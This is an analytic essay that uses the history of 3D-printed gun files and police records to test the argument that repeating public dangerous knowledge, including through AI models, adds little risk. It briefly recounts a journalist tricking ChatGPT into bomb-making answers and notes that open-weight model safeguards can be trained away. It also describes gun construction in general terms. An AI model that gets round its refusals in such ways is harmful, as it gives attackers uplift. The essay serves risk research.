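# Does publishing dangerous information lead to attacks? 3D-printed gun files and the argument about AI misuse

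## The gun-file dispute and the argument drawn from it

A gun file is a digital design that a 3D printer can use to make a firearm or part of one. In May 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed put free files online for a whole gun, a plastic single-shot pistol called the Liberator. Politicians, police and newspapers in the United States, Britain and Israel warned of smuggled guns, assassinations and hijackings. Thirteen years later the designs are much better and still free, and the mass violence that some people predicted has not followed.

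People now cite that history when they debate how much harm AI models add by explaining dangerous knowledge. The models can explain a good deal of it, though most is already public. Some people make the argument from availability, which the gun files seem to support: the information was already public and little harm came of it, so making it easier to get adds little risk.

### The Liberator

Defense Distributed first fired the pistol by remote control in central Texas on 1 May 2013, with a Forbes reporter watching, according to IEEE Spectrum's *3-D Printed Gun's First Shot Has Big Implications*. The files went online a few days later (accounts differ between 3 and 5 May). The design had taken eight months and an $8,000 printer bought on eBay, according to the BBC's *Downloads for 3D-printed Liberator gun reach 100,000*. The group's founder was a law student named Cody Wilson. He wanted to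 prove gun control futile by letting anyone with an internet connection make a firearm at home, according to ICSR's *Behind the Mask* (2023), a study of a later gun designer. Wilson told Forbes, "I recognize that this tool might be used to harm people," in remarks that HuffPost UK's *3D Printed Gun Blueprints Downloaded Over 100,000 Times* repeated.

Downloads reached about 100,000 in two days, according to Defense Distributed itself. One of its developers, Haroon Khalid, gave the figure to Forbes, and Reason's *3-D Printed Gun's Blueprints Downloaded 100,000 Times Already* reprinted the Forbes report. Six months later, the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) put the figure at more than 100,000 in a letter to a senator, ATF (2013), without giving a source. Most of the downloads were in the United States, followed by Spain, Brazil, Germany and the UK. It is not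 known how many of them led to a printed pistol. The files were free and in the news, so some people may have downloaded them only out of curiosity.

The State Department soon told Wilson to take the files down, which began years of litigation. Wilson complied but said that removing them from all public access "might be an impossible standard", Smithsonian Magazine's *3-D Printed Gun Plans Are Going to Be on the Internet* reported. The file-sharing site the Pirate Bay already had copies by then.

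### From file to gun

A gun file describes a shape, which software divides into thin horizontal layers. The printer lays down melted plastic one layer at a time to form each part, and someone then has to put the parts together. The printer does work that once took a machinist, which alarmed people in 2013, but the file does not determine how good the gun will be. *Printing Insecurity* (Walther, 2014), an early academic review of the danger, reports that when the ATF test-fired Liberators, some exploded and others fired with lethal force, depending heavily on the plastic. Austrian police testers had to change the barrel after every shot.

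What else the maker needs depends on the kind of gun. The weapons consultancy Armament Research Services distinguishes three kinds, and much confusion comes from applying facts about one kind to another.

A fully printed gun, such as the Liberator, is plastic except for a few small items like the firing pin. Its maker needs a printer and ammunition but no regulated gun part. But the gun is weak and fragile, and ProtectUK, the British counter-terrorism police's advice service, says this fragility limited its use by criminals and terrorists.

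A hybrid has metal where firing puts the most stress on the gun and printed plastic elsewhere. The maker gets the metal parts from unregulated goods, so the gun needs no licensed component, though it takes more work to make. A designer using the name JStark1809 developed the best-known hybrid, the FGC-9, for people outside the United States. Hybrids can perform almost as well as commercial guns. According to ProtectUK, they also demand less skill than their complexity suggests, which makes them more appealing to people without criminal contacts.

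The last kind has a printed frame and factory-made parts that the maker buys, including the barrel. The frame, or receiver, holds the gun together, and American law generally counts only this part as the firearm. These guns are the most reliable of those with printed parts because nearly all their important parts are factory-made, but making them depends on gun parts being freely sold. Defense Distributed published a receiver file for the AR-15 rifle before it released the Liberator.

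So the file removes a different obstacle in each case. An American with a parts kit can avoid the serial number and the background check, while a European building a hybrid no longer needs to know a smuggler. Both still need ammunition, which is easy to get in Texas but much harder in Britain, where ProtectUK counts it as a barrier to terrorists.

### What people predicted

Two New York Democrats, Representative Steve Israel and Senator Charles Schumer, immediately warned about printed guns. In a statement carried by the Christian Science Monitor's *Plastic guns made by 3-D printers*, Israel said that checkpoints, background checks and gun regulations would do little good if criminals could print guns and walk them through metal detectors. Schumer said that a felon or a spousal abuser could open "a gun factory in their garage". Mother Jones (2013) printed a version of his remark that referred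 to a felon or a terrorist instead. Senator Markey's office warned that guns could pass undetected into airports, secure buildings and schools.

Journalists staged demonstrations with printed pistols. The Mail on Sunday printed a Liberator on a £1,700 machine and took it aboard a Eurostar train. Reason's *U.K. Newspaper 3D-Prints Pistol, Security Freakout Ensues* quotes the paper's account of experts calling for airports to review their procedures. The stunt proved less than it seemed to, because the reporter had left the firing pin and ammunition behind, as Walther points out, and ammunition is harder to get past a detector. In Israel, a Channel 10 reporter carried a Liberator through Knesset security with a hidden camera, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Could a plastic gun kill the prime minister?*

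A Homeland Security bulletin of 21 May concluded that "limiting access may be impossible." Fox News made the bulletin public in *Homeland Security bulletin warns 3D printed guns may be impossible to stop*. A law-enforcement source told the channel that the worry was securing large, high-profile events or events the President attended.

The ATF made a narrower forecast. In November 2013, its officials told NPR that the gun was lethal, hard to detect and a potential problem for airports, arenas and courthouses (*Plastic Guns Made With 3-D Printers Pose New Security Concerns*, Michigan Public, 2013). But they were not too worried about gang members or ordinary felons, who had better guns to choose from. The agency had no pending criminal investigations into illegal possession of such weapons.

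Schumer expected many people legally barred from owning guns to arm themselves, while the ATF expected that a rare and determined attacker might find a plastic gun worth the trouble. Years with little printed-gun crime are much stronger evidence against Schumer's prediction than against the ATF's, because assassinations and hijackings are rare whatever the weapon.

Some people doubted the danger from the start. Mother Jones recalled that an earlier feared wave of plastic guns had never really arrived. Walther thought a knife might serve a hijacker better than a pistol with one bullet, since the hijacker would lose his hold over the passengers after the first shot. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016), at George Mason University, responded to such doubts by noting that an assassin needs only one shot, and that the Channel 10 reporters had come within metres of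 Prime Minister Netanyahu.

### The argument applied to guns

By 2018 the doubts had become a general case for not worrying much. Reichental (2018), in *3D-Printed Guns Aren't as Threatening as You Think*, an opinion piece in Fortune by an investor in 3D printing, argued that making a gun still took craftsmanship, that buying one was easier and cheaper, and that no judge's order would stop the files from spreading. Set out in full, the argument from availability goes like this:

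1. Since May 2013 anyone with an internet connection has been able to get the files for a whole gun, and nobody can recall the copies.
2. If the lack of a design had been what held attackers back, attacks with printed guns would have risen sharply once designs were free.
3. They did not rise sharply.
4. So something else holds attackers back, such as the skill to build the gun, the supply of ammunition, the ease of getting an ordinary gun instead, or a shortage of people who want to kill.
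5. Therefore making the designs easier still to get adds little risk, and suppressing them prevents little harm.

Wilson cannot accept this argument because he published the files to defeat gun control, which Schumer feared they would do. Anyone who argues from availability has to hold that both men overestimated the files' effect.

The first premise is secure. The third has to be checked carefully against police and court records, because American police recovered far more privately made firearms in 2021 than in 2019. (A privately made firearm, or ghost gun, is any gun made outside a licensed factory, usually without a serial number; printed guns are one kind.) The move from step 4 to step 5 assumes a bottleneck, meaning one part of the process limits success and improving the others changes little. If skill is the bottleneck, more files do not help. But a design that requires less skill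 eases the bottleneck itself, and hybrids have been moving in that direction. Reichental's advice to just buy a gun also assumes a buyer who can pass an American background check or does not need to, so it is no use to a teenager in Birmingham.

One version of the argument does not depend on the record since 2013. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, observed that people might already be able to make non-metal guns from materials sold at most hardware stores, with poor results, and that desktop printers could make the job more efficient. On that view, the Liberator should be judged by how much it improved on what people could already do.

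### The argument applied to AI

AI researchers call that quantity marginal risk, meaning the harm that a new source of information adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) brought the term into the debate over open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Once the model is released, as with a gun file, its developer cannot revoke the copies or see what people do with them.

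Uplift is how much a tool, such as an AI model, measurably improves a person's ability to do a harmful task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual way to measure it, which is to compare people who have the model with people who have, say, only the internet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists such "uplift studies" among its research priorities. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing or from one another and that written instructions do not fully convey.

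With those terms the argument carries over:

1. What an AI model can tell a user about a dangerous task is already public, in books, papers and web pages.
2. Someone who means harm can find it there with about as little trouble.
3. That public knowledge has led to few attacks, as with the gun files, because the bottleneck lies elsewhere, in materials, tacit knowledge or intent.
4. Therefore a model that repeats or explains public knowledge adds little marginal risk, and safeguards (the trained refusals and filters that stop a model from helping with harmful requests) prevent little harm.

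Jesse Walker made this case in *The Night I Asked ChatGPT How To Build a Bomb*, published in the June 2024 issue of the libertarian magazine Reason. Walker recounts spending more than an hour tricking the chatbot into answering, then finding a guide through Google in under five minutes. Walker wrote that people who worried about chatbots were looking at a new route to easily available information and "mistaking it for an actual new source of information".

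This evidence comes from one evening with an early version of ChatGPT. The comparison covers only the time needed to find a text, not what a person could do with it afterwards, and Walker says the accuracy of the answers was unknown. Walker was also wise to qualify the verdict on chatbots with "at this point at least". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published by February 2026, says that AI systems let novices find relevant information and put it in context faster than internet searches alone, and that they can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. If that is right, premise 2 is now doubtful, and premise 3 is somewhat doubtful too, because it assumes that tacit knowledge remains hard to get.

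One version of the argument includes other AI models in the baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for comparing each open-weight release with existing tools and proprietary models, and accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also criticizes most evaluations for not systematically comparing models with those alternatives. Similarly, Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse in 2024 and concluded that, for most of them, past studies did not clearly assess the marginal risk.

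The variant has a weakness that the web-search version lacks. Each model released on these grounds becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of releases could add a great deal in total even if each adds almost nothing to the one before.

### Three questions that people run together

At least one documented attack has involved published gun designs. ProtectUK notes that designs shared online played a part in the terrorist attack in Halle, Germany.

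One case is very weak evidence about whether attacks became more frequent. Answering that question requires counts from before and after the release, by people who looked equally hard in both periods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* runs into this difficulty with cyberattacks, where a recorded rise could come from attackers using AI or from defenders getting better at detection.

The question about marginal risk is whether the attacks would have happened anyway, and its answer can differ from the answers to the other two questions. Someone who shoots a person with a printed pistol may have had a factory-made one within reach. Walther thought that an unregistered metal gun was probably easier to get than a printed one. In that case, the attacker used the file, but it added no harm. A technology can also add harm that barely shows in the yearly totals. According to the same AI safety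 report, AI's contribution to the growth in data theft and ransomware has been limited and probably secondary to other causes, but some of the attackers would have been unlikely to act without it.

The conclusion of the argument from availability is about the third question, but its evidence, the absence of a wave of attacks, is about the second. The inference can be sound, but it requires some idea of what the same people would have done without the information, as well as a count of attacks.

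## How to reason from public information to attacks

An attack needs several things at once, and information is only one of them. A simple model makes this explicit:

successful attacks per year = attempts × chance of having the information × chance of having the skill × chance of getting the materials

As an invented example, suppose 100 people a year attempt some kind of attack. The instructions are public, so everyone has the information and that factor is 1. One person in ten has the skill (0.1), and one in ten can get the materials (0.1). Then 100 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 gives one successful attack a year. Now suppose a new tool explains the hard parts so well that half of these people have the skill. Five attacks a year now succeed, even though the information is no more public than before.

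Knowing that information is public gives us a value for only one of the four factors. Setting that value to 1 is generous, because a text online helps only people who find it, understand it and can tell it from bad texts.

Multiplying the chances also assumes that skill and materials are unrelated. Suppose instead that the ten people who can get the materials are the same ten who have the skill, perhaps because both come with working in a certain trade. Then ten attacks succeed, and teaching the skill to forty more people adds none, because none of the forty can get the materials. Materials are a true bottleneck here, but in the first version they were just as scarce and better teaching still multiplied the attacks by five. So even when materials are the hard part, a tool can lead to more attacks if the people who can get them still lack something it supplies.

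In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built larger models of this kind for nine types of cyberattack, using the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They estimated these factors without AI, then estimated how they would change with AI models that reached given scores on two hacking tests. Nine human experts supplied estimates for one scenario, and language models playing the part of experts supplied them at larger scale. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available at the time raised the estimated damage. The increase came from both the quantity and the quality of attacks, with no single factor driving it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their human experts disagreed far more about quantities,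 such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success.

### Attempts and the choice of weapon

The simple model assumes that the number of attempts stays at 100. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which shows how a developer might argue that its safeguards are good enough, also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year. In it, the AI assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. This simplifies the arithmetic, but an easier method may attract people who would never have tried a hard one. If the invented tool also tripled the attempts to 300, there would be 15 successes a year instead of five.

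People disagree about whether AI does attract more attempts. *Propaganda or Science* (1a3orn, 2023), a pseudonymous writer's long critique of the evidence on AI and bioterrorism, quotes a paper arguing that if AI assistants make laboratory work look achievable, "more groups and individuals might try their hand". 1a3orn asks why AI in particular would create that impression when YouTube videos, textbooks and gene-editing lessons for beginners already exist. When other researchers wrote that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior", 1a3orn rewrote their paragraph with Google search in place of AI and pointed out that few people would ban search because of it. That is a good reply to anyone who wants a ban on those grounds alone, but it doesn't show that search engines left the number of attempts unchanged.

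Attackers may also switch weapons. A printed pistol that replaces a bought one adds no harm, but if it replaces a knife, the number of attacks stays the same and more people may die. If the new information leads an attacker to give up a workable plan for one that fails, it has saved lives. Counting attacks with one weapon can therefore make the information look more or less harmful than it is.

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gives a reason to expect that publicity affects which method an attacker chooses. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data, such as a weapon's blueprint, can be hazardous, and so can a general idea, because learning that something is possible can encourage a capable person to try it. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent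 idea that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker faces "a vast search task", and public alarm about one of them shortens the search.

In those terms, the Liberator's file was a data hazard, the news that the pistol had fired was an idea hazard, and the coverage of experts' worries about airports was an attention hazard. But heavy-handed suppression can also draw attention. Bostrom notes that an adversary may infer that a concealed idea is valuable, and that *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The paper catalogues these harms but doesn't estimate how common or serious they are. It gives a reason to doubt that public information is harmless, but doesn't measure how much harm repeating it does.

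### The substitution and blocker tests

1a3orn proposes two tests for anyone who wants to ban open-weight models because they might help people make biological weapons.

The substitution test requires evidence that the model provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere. An explanation of gunpowder fails this test because people can easily get the same information from an encyclopedia, a textbook or the novel *Blood Meridian*.

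The blocker test requires evidence that a lack of the information is a significant part of what stops people from carrying out attacks. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks. 1a3orn reasons that if knowledge is only 0.1% of the difficulty, an AI model can remove only that 0.1%.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) supports the second test. It describes a biological attack as a chain that runs from intention to information to making and releasing a live agent. It cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials for the stages after information. Its finding that AI models posed no immediate risk applies to models from 2024 and earlier, but its advice to study the whole chain doesn't depend on that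 finding.

Both tests are reasonable demands for evidence, but they are easy to apply too loosely. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined a claim by AI companies that resembles the substitution argument, that relaxing safeguards adds little risk once a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. For misuse, they found that this holds only if attackers know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. They thought the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. The same conditions apply when the alternative is a textbook. A novice may not know which textbook to read, may be unable to follow it, and may get much more from the book with an AI tutor than from either alone.

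The 99.9% figure can also mislead, because it treats difficulty as something that adds up, like hours of work. In the simple model, chances multiply, so removing even the smaller obstacle can greatly increase the number of attacks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people try each year, one in ten knows enough, and one in a thousand can get the materials. That gives 0.01 successes a year, or one a century. If everyone knew enough, there would be one a decade, ten times as many, even though getting the materials is by far the bigger obstacle.

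A risk that grows tenfold may still be very small, so *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms. For example, a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% increase in deaths from sharks, because heart attacks already kill so many. Whether one attack a decade is tolerable depends on how many people it kills.

### The marginal-risk framework

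Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea of marginal risk into a procedure for assessing open-weight models, with six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence of what the models add, given that risk and those defences.
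5. Work out how easily people could defend against the addition, perhaps with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They worked through two cases. One was the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the new models too, and the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, so they judged the marginal risk low. This judgement, made in February 2024, assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders.

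The other case was sexual images of people made without their consent. People had long been able to make these with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000. But open models could be adapted to depict a specific person, and non-experts could then easily use the adapted models, even on a laptop. Several incidents had done clear harm, and the authors judged the marginal risk considerable. This case is a problem for the argument from availability, because the methods had been public for years and an easier tool still added harm.

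They found six of the seven past studies they checked incomplete, but they add that these studies aren't necessarily flawed. An incomplete study cannot show on its own whether risk increased.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework cannot weigh a model's benefits against its risks or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. A comparison made on release day can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that people can later weaken a model's protections by training it further.

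The result also depends heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparison with a world without modern AI from comparison with the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. A model could add a lot of risk by the first measure and almost none by the second. The choice affects safeguards. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that with this kind of comparison, risk could build up unnoticed from one release to the next.

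### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Defenders read published information too. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what decides whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. Attackers gain less if they would have got the knowledge anyway or can't use it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", where they can apply the knowledge but couldn't discover it themselves. Defenders gain more if the knowledge leads to a fix and the fix is easy to spread.

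Software flaws meet these criteria well. Attackers could often have found the flaw themselves, and the maker can usually write a patch within weeks and send it to users over the internet. Door locks meet them less well. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete fix was to replace the lock system in each building. Nuclear engineering meets them least, because a design for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone defend against a nuclear attack.

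Publishing a gun file is more like publishing a flaw in a lock than a flaw in software. Police in America and Austria did learn from test-firing Liberators, but courthouse security can't be updated everywhere with a patch, as software can.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argued that publishing AI research would reduce security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that attacks using AI tend to exploit social habits, which are hard to patch. For example, criminals had already used a faked voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and people can't easily stop recognising one another by voice. The paper dates from the controversy over GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. It is about publishing research rather than answering users' questions.

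One of its points applies well to AI, though. Knowledge that takes little ability to use extends the Goldilocks zone to less capable people. A chatbot could have that effect by explaining a public text, without adding new facts.

They also reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing anyway. If everyone reasons from what others will do, nobody is responsible for the result, so researchers should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

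### What thirteen quiet years can prove

The argument from availability relies on something not happening, and there is a standard way to calculate how much that is worth. Suppose that attacks of some kind happen at random at a constant rate of r per year. The chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, set that chance to 5% and solve for r:

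e^(−rT) = 0.05, so r = ln(20)/T, or about 3/T

For 13 years without an attack, this 95% upper bound is 0.23 attacks a year, or roughly one every four years. In *Detecting a single event*, Martin Bland, a health statistician at the University of York, uses a stricter cut-off of 2.5% and gives 0.25 for 13 trials without an event. For printed guns, "attack" here has to mean something large, say a hundred deaths, because published designs played a part in the Halle attack.

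The bound of 0.23 is an upper limit on the plausible rate. A rate much above it would make 13 years without an event surprising, but the bound isn't evidence that the true rate is near 0.23. The true rate could be a hundredth of that, or zero. Bland explains that the best estimate from a run with no events is zero, but that this doesn't prove an event will never happen.

How reassuring the bound is depends on the size of the event:

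| Deaths per event | Highest rate compatible with 13 quiet years | Expected deaths per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 a year | 23 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.23 a year | 230,000 |

If we had no other evidence, it would take about 130,000 years without an attack to bring the second figure down to 23 deaths a year. Most people surely think million-death attacks are much rarer than one every four years, but that belief must come from something other than the 13-year record, such as knowledge of how hard these weapons are to make.

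1a3orn and a reader also disagreed about the size of the worst case. 1a3orn wrote that the 2001 anthrax attacks killed five people, and that even a hundred such attacks could be worth accepting if open models sped up cures for several cancers. The reader replied that known bioterror cases are a poor guide, because the worst outcomes could be vastly larger and it can be hard to tell where an outbreak came from.

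That difficulty also affects the calculation. *Null Experiments. Setting Confidence Limits When No Counts Are Observed*, a guide for physicists, gives the example of a search for a rare radioactive decay with a detector that catches only 20% of events, so 100 days of observation count as only 20. Likewise, if investigators would recognise only half of a given kind of attack, 13 years without one count as six and a half, and the bound doubles to 0.46 a year. People might well overlook AI's part in a fraud, though few would overlook a massacre with a printed gun.

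A record without attacks also limits only the product of the factors in the simple model, so we can't tell from it which factor is small. Suppose ten people try each year, and one in ten has the skill and one in ten the materials. That gives an average of 0.1 successful attacks a year. The average is the same if one person tries each decade and always succeeds. Thirteen years without an attack would be unsurprising in either case. But a tool that gave half of those who try the necessary skill would multiply attacks by five in the first case and have no effect in the second, where attacks are rare only because few people try.

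Finally, the bound fails if the rate is changing. Suppose the rate was almost zero for twelve years and then jumped to one attack a year when a better tool appeared. The chance of getting through the thirteenth year without an attack would be about 37%, even though the current rate was more than four times the upper bound. The years before a printed gun became reliable, or before an AI model could coach a novice, are therefore weak evidence about the risk from the newer version. If a capability has existed for one year, only that year counts toward T, and 3/T gives an upper bound of three attacks a year.

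## What police and court records show about 3D-printed guns

Police have found far more printed guns since 2021 than in the eight years before, but there are still few records of anyone firing one at a person. Both are hard to measure because the American system for tracing crime guns recorded printed ones poorly until August 2024, and many police forces elsewhere publish no figures. Researchers have had to rely on news reports, court files and figures from individual forces.

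### Reported cases worldwide

Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues collected 186 cases for *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (2024), mostly by searching news sites, police statements, blogs and social media, mainly in English, German, Spanish and French. About 5% came from conversations with forensic and firearms experts. A case could be anything from one printed part to a whole workshop, so 186 is the number of events, not guns.

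The first case was the arrest of a man in Japan in mid-2014 for possessing several printed guns. The yearly number of cases stayed in single digits until 2020, then rose sharply from 2021. Data collection ended in August 2023.

Police seized guns, parts or equipment in 164 of the 186 cases, with no report that the guns had been fired. In eight cases someone fired a gun, on purpose or by accident, whether or not anyone was hurt. The rest were four offers for sale, three buybacks (events where people can hand in guns without penalty) and seven others, such as reports from war zones. Of the eight guns fired, two were factory-made weapons with a printed part that made them fully automatic, two had printed pistol frames and one was an FGC-9, the hybrid that needs no regulated parts. Little is known about the other three.

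Eight cases in nine years is very few. Schaufelbühl and colleagues suggest that the authorities may choose not to publicise such cases, or that people may have used printed guns very rarely. The second explanation seems more likely for killings, since shootings usually get more press than seizures. But investigators may never learn that a gun was printed if the shooter throws it in a river, and printed guns often leave fainter marks on bullets and cartridges than ordinary guns do.

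Some of the jump in 2021 could also come from when the researchers began collecting reports, in February of that year. From then on they could save reports as they appeared, while for earlier years they depended on what was still online. *Printing Violence* (2025), a paper by the American gun-control group Everytown, cites a thirteenfold rise in this dataset from 2017–2019 to 2020–2022, and some of that rise could have the same cause.

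North America had 110 of the cases, Europe 45 and Oceania 17. The United States had 70, more than any other country, but Canada had about five times as many per person as the United States, and Australia about three times as many. The search found none in Africa, but it may have missed cases there because of the languages it used.

### Far-right cases

A separate tally, which covers only right-wing extremists, lists 35 incidents between January 2017 and 1 June 2024. It draws on court records, government reports and daily reading of newspapers in six languages. There were four incidents in 2020, eight each in 2021 and 2022, and eleven in 2023. The suspects tried to make or acquire a gun in 23 of the 35 incidents (one breakdown gives 22) and had only gun files in the other 12.

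Nineteen of the incidents were part of a violent plot, according to police or press reports, and in 13 of those the printed gun was the only kind of firearm the plotters planned to use. These plots are better evidence of danger than a count of seizures, because the people involved wanted to hurt someone and had chosen this weapon. But the plots don't show that these people could have made a working gun. A British court convicted one man of terrorism offences although he had failed to make anything resembling a gun.

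Britain had nine of the 35 cases, more than any other country. Strict gun laws may push British extremists towards printing. British prosecutors can also bring a terrorism charge against someone just for having the files, and three of the nine cases involved only possession of files. Having the same files is generally legal in the United States, so a similar case there might never reach court.

The tally leaves out suspects whose ideology was unclear, such as two brothers in New York who were indicted in 2024. Police had found two loaded printed pistols and homemade bombs in an apartment in Queens, along with a list of targets that included police officers, judges and celebrities.

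At least six of the 23 people or groups who tried to get a printed gun already had ordinary ones. In 17 cases, the suspects wanted a printed gun because they could not get an ordinary one or feared that buying one would alert the police. In those cases, the files may have removed a real obstacle.

### What American police recover

Everytown (2025) gathered crime-gun records from 52 American cities, 20 of which had five years of data on printed guns. Those 20 cities recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to WYSU's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025). Everytown rounds this roughly tenfold rise up to a 1,000% increase, but the increase is about 920%.

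The data cover the same 20 cities throughout, so the total cannot rise merely because more cities start counting. But officers in those cities may have got better at recognising printed guns, which would also raise the total. The cities gave the data only to Everytown, which campaigns for tighter gun laws, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

Printed guns are still a small share of the crime guns police recover. Cities in Everytown's wider dataset each recovered an average of about 1,600 crime guns a year. If the 20 cities were typical of that dataset, printed guns made up around 1% of the crime guns their police recovered in 2024.

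In The Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025), Nick Suplina, a senior vice president at Everytown, says recoveries of 3D-printed guns in some cities are doubling or tripling every year, as recoveries of kit-built ghost guns did when those guns first spread. Average growth across the 20 cities was a little slower, about 79% a year. His comparison still holds up quite well, because national recoveries of all privately made firearms grew by about 76% a year between 2017 and 2022.

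Those national figures come from the ATF, which traces guns for police forces. The counts of privately made firearms below are from its *Privately Made Firearms Updates and New Analysis*, and the totals for all guns are from its *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*. The last column is the count of privately made firearms divided by the total for all guns.

| Year | Privately made firearms traced | All guns traced | Share |
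|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | 337,903 | 0.5% |
| 2018 | 2,648 | 354,195 | 0.7% |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 365,937 | 1.6% |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 404,518 | 2.1% |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 460,024 | 4.2% |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 521,559 | 5.2% |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 515,121 | 5.3% |

Other accounts give different shares, possibly because the ATF publishes two totals. It received 654,064 trace requests in 2023, and dividing by that total gives 4.2%. But those requests also cover guns that foreign police recovered and guns from earlier years, so 515,121 is the better denominator.

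The ATF does not say how many of the 27,490 guns were printed. Its category also includes pistols that people assembled from commercial kits, which were typical of the early recoveries. CBS News reports that police recover few printed guns compared with kit-built ones, so the national rise is mostly due to kits rather than gun files.

The national figures are also an imperfect measure of how many such guns exist. The ATF attributes the rise to more people making them and to police better identifying and reporting them, and it thinks many recovered guns never enter its system. Over the seven years, the ATF linked the 92,702 traced guns to about 1,692 homicide-related offences, including attempts, and 4,106 other violent offences. Most of the rest came from cases such as illegal possession.

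*NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026) reports that New York City police seized 199 ghost guns between 1 January and 10 August 2026. That was up from 168 in the same months of 2025 but well below the 304 of 2024. In all of 2020, they recovered 10. Ghost guns were about 6% of all the guns police seized in 2026. The totals don't separate printed guns from those made from kits, but a police spokesperson told Kriegstein that printed ones were still increasing, which would fit a move from kits to printers after governments restricted the kits.

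### Printed parts for factory-made guns

Printed conversion devices may do more harm than printed guns. These small parts turn a semi-automatic gun, which fires once for each pull of the trigger, into a machine gun. American law treats the part itself as a machine gun, so the ATF includes it among privately made firearms. The ATF traced 658 conversion devices in 2019 and 5,816 in 2023. Everytown reports that seventeen cities with five years of data recovered seven times as many conversion devices for Glock pistols in 2024 as in 2020.

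Neither source reports how many of the conversion devices were 3D-printed, and metal versions exist too. But an ordinary American customer cannot buy one in a shop, so a file for printing one provides something the legal market does not. The usual reply that Americans can simply buy a gun therefore does not apply to these devices.

In November 2020 the authorities arrested a West Virginia man who had sold more than 600 printed conversion devices online. One of his customers was Steven Carrillo, an Air Force sergeant who had killed two people and injured three that year in attacks on security personnel and police in California. The court documents and press reports don't specify whether Carrillo used a gun with one of the printed parts. If he did, the attacks would be among the deadliest involving a gun file.

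### Makers, sellers and buyers

Headlines about seizures can overstate how many working guns police found. On 20 October 2026, New Zealand police searched a house in Kaiapoi, near Christchurch. Otago Daily Times' *‘Consequences could be devastating’* (2026) carried the words "Hundreds of 3D-printed guns seized in police raid". The police statement, published in LiveNews.co.nz's *One before the courts after hundreds of illegal 3D printed firearms* (2026), lists five fully working printed guns. Most of the hundreds of items were parts, including 64 springs.

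A count of five is arguably too low, since police also found 50 receivers and a printer running when they arrived. Police said that guns that did not work yet might have worked later. Counting only finished guns misses what a workshop could have produced, although counting parts exaggerates the number of weapons.

The same choice affects national figures. During a joint operation with Australia from 19 to 25 October 2026, New Zealand police seized 67 illegal guns and 1,489 printed parts, according to News Wire's *39 arrested, 67 guns seized in NZ trans-Tasman firearms crackdown* (2026). Buybacks can also distort the numbers. Schaufelbühl and colleagues report that one man boasted of earning $21,000 in gift cards at an American buyback by handing in printed guns and parts made from about $50 of materials. The organisers then changed the rules.

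Police elsewhere have also found workshops and individual makers. In August 2026 Australian detectives charged a solicitor in Moree, New South Wales, after allegedly seizing four guns and weapon blueprints (NBN News, *Solicitor charged over 3D printed firearms*, 2026). In 2024 officials had seized 21 printed guns from one home in Perth. A British court sentenced a man who built a printed sub-machine gun to 13 years and eight months in prison (National Crime Agency, *Armourer who built 3D printed sub-machine gun jailed*). In Ontario, police submitted five privately made firearms of all kinds, not only printed ones, to the provincial tracing programme in 2020 and 213 in 2023.

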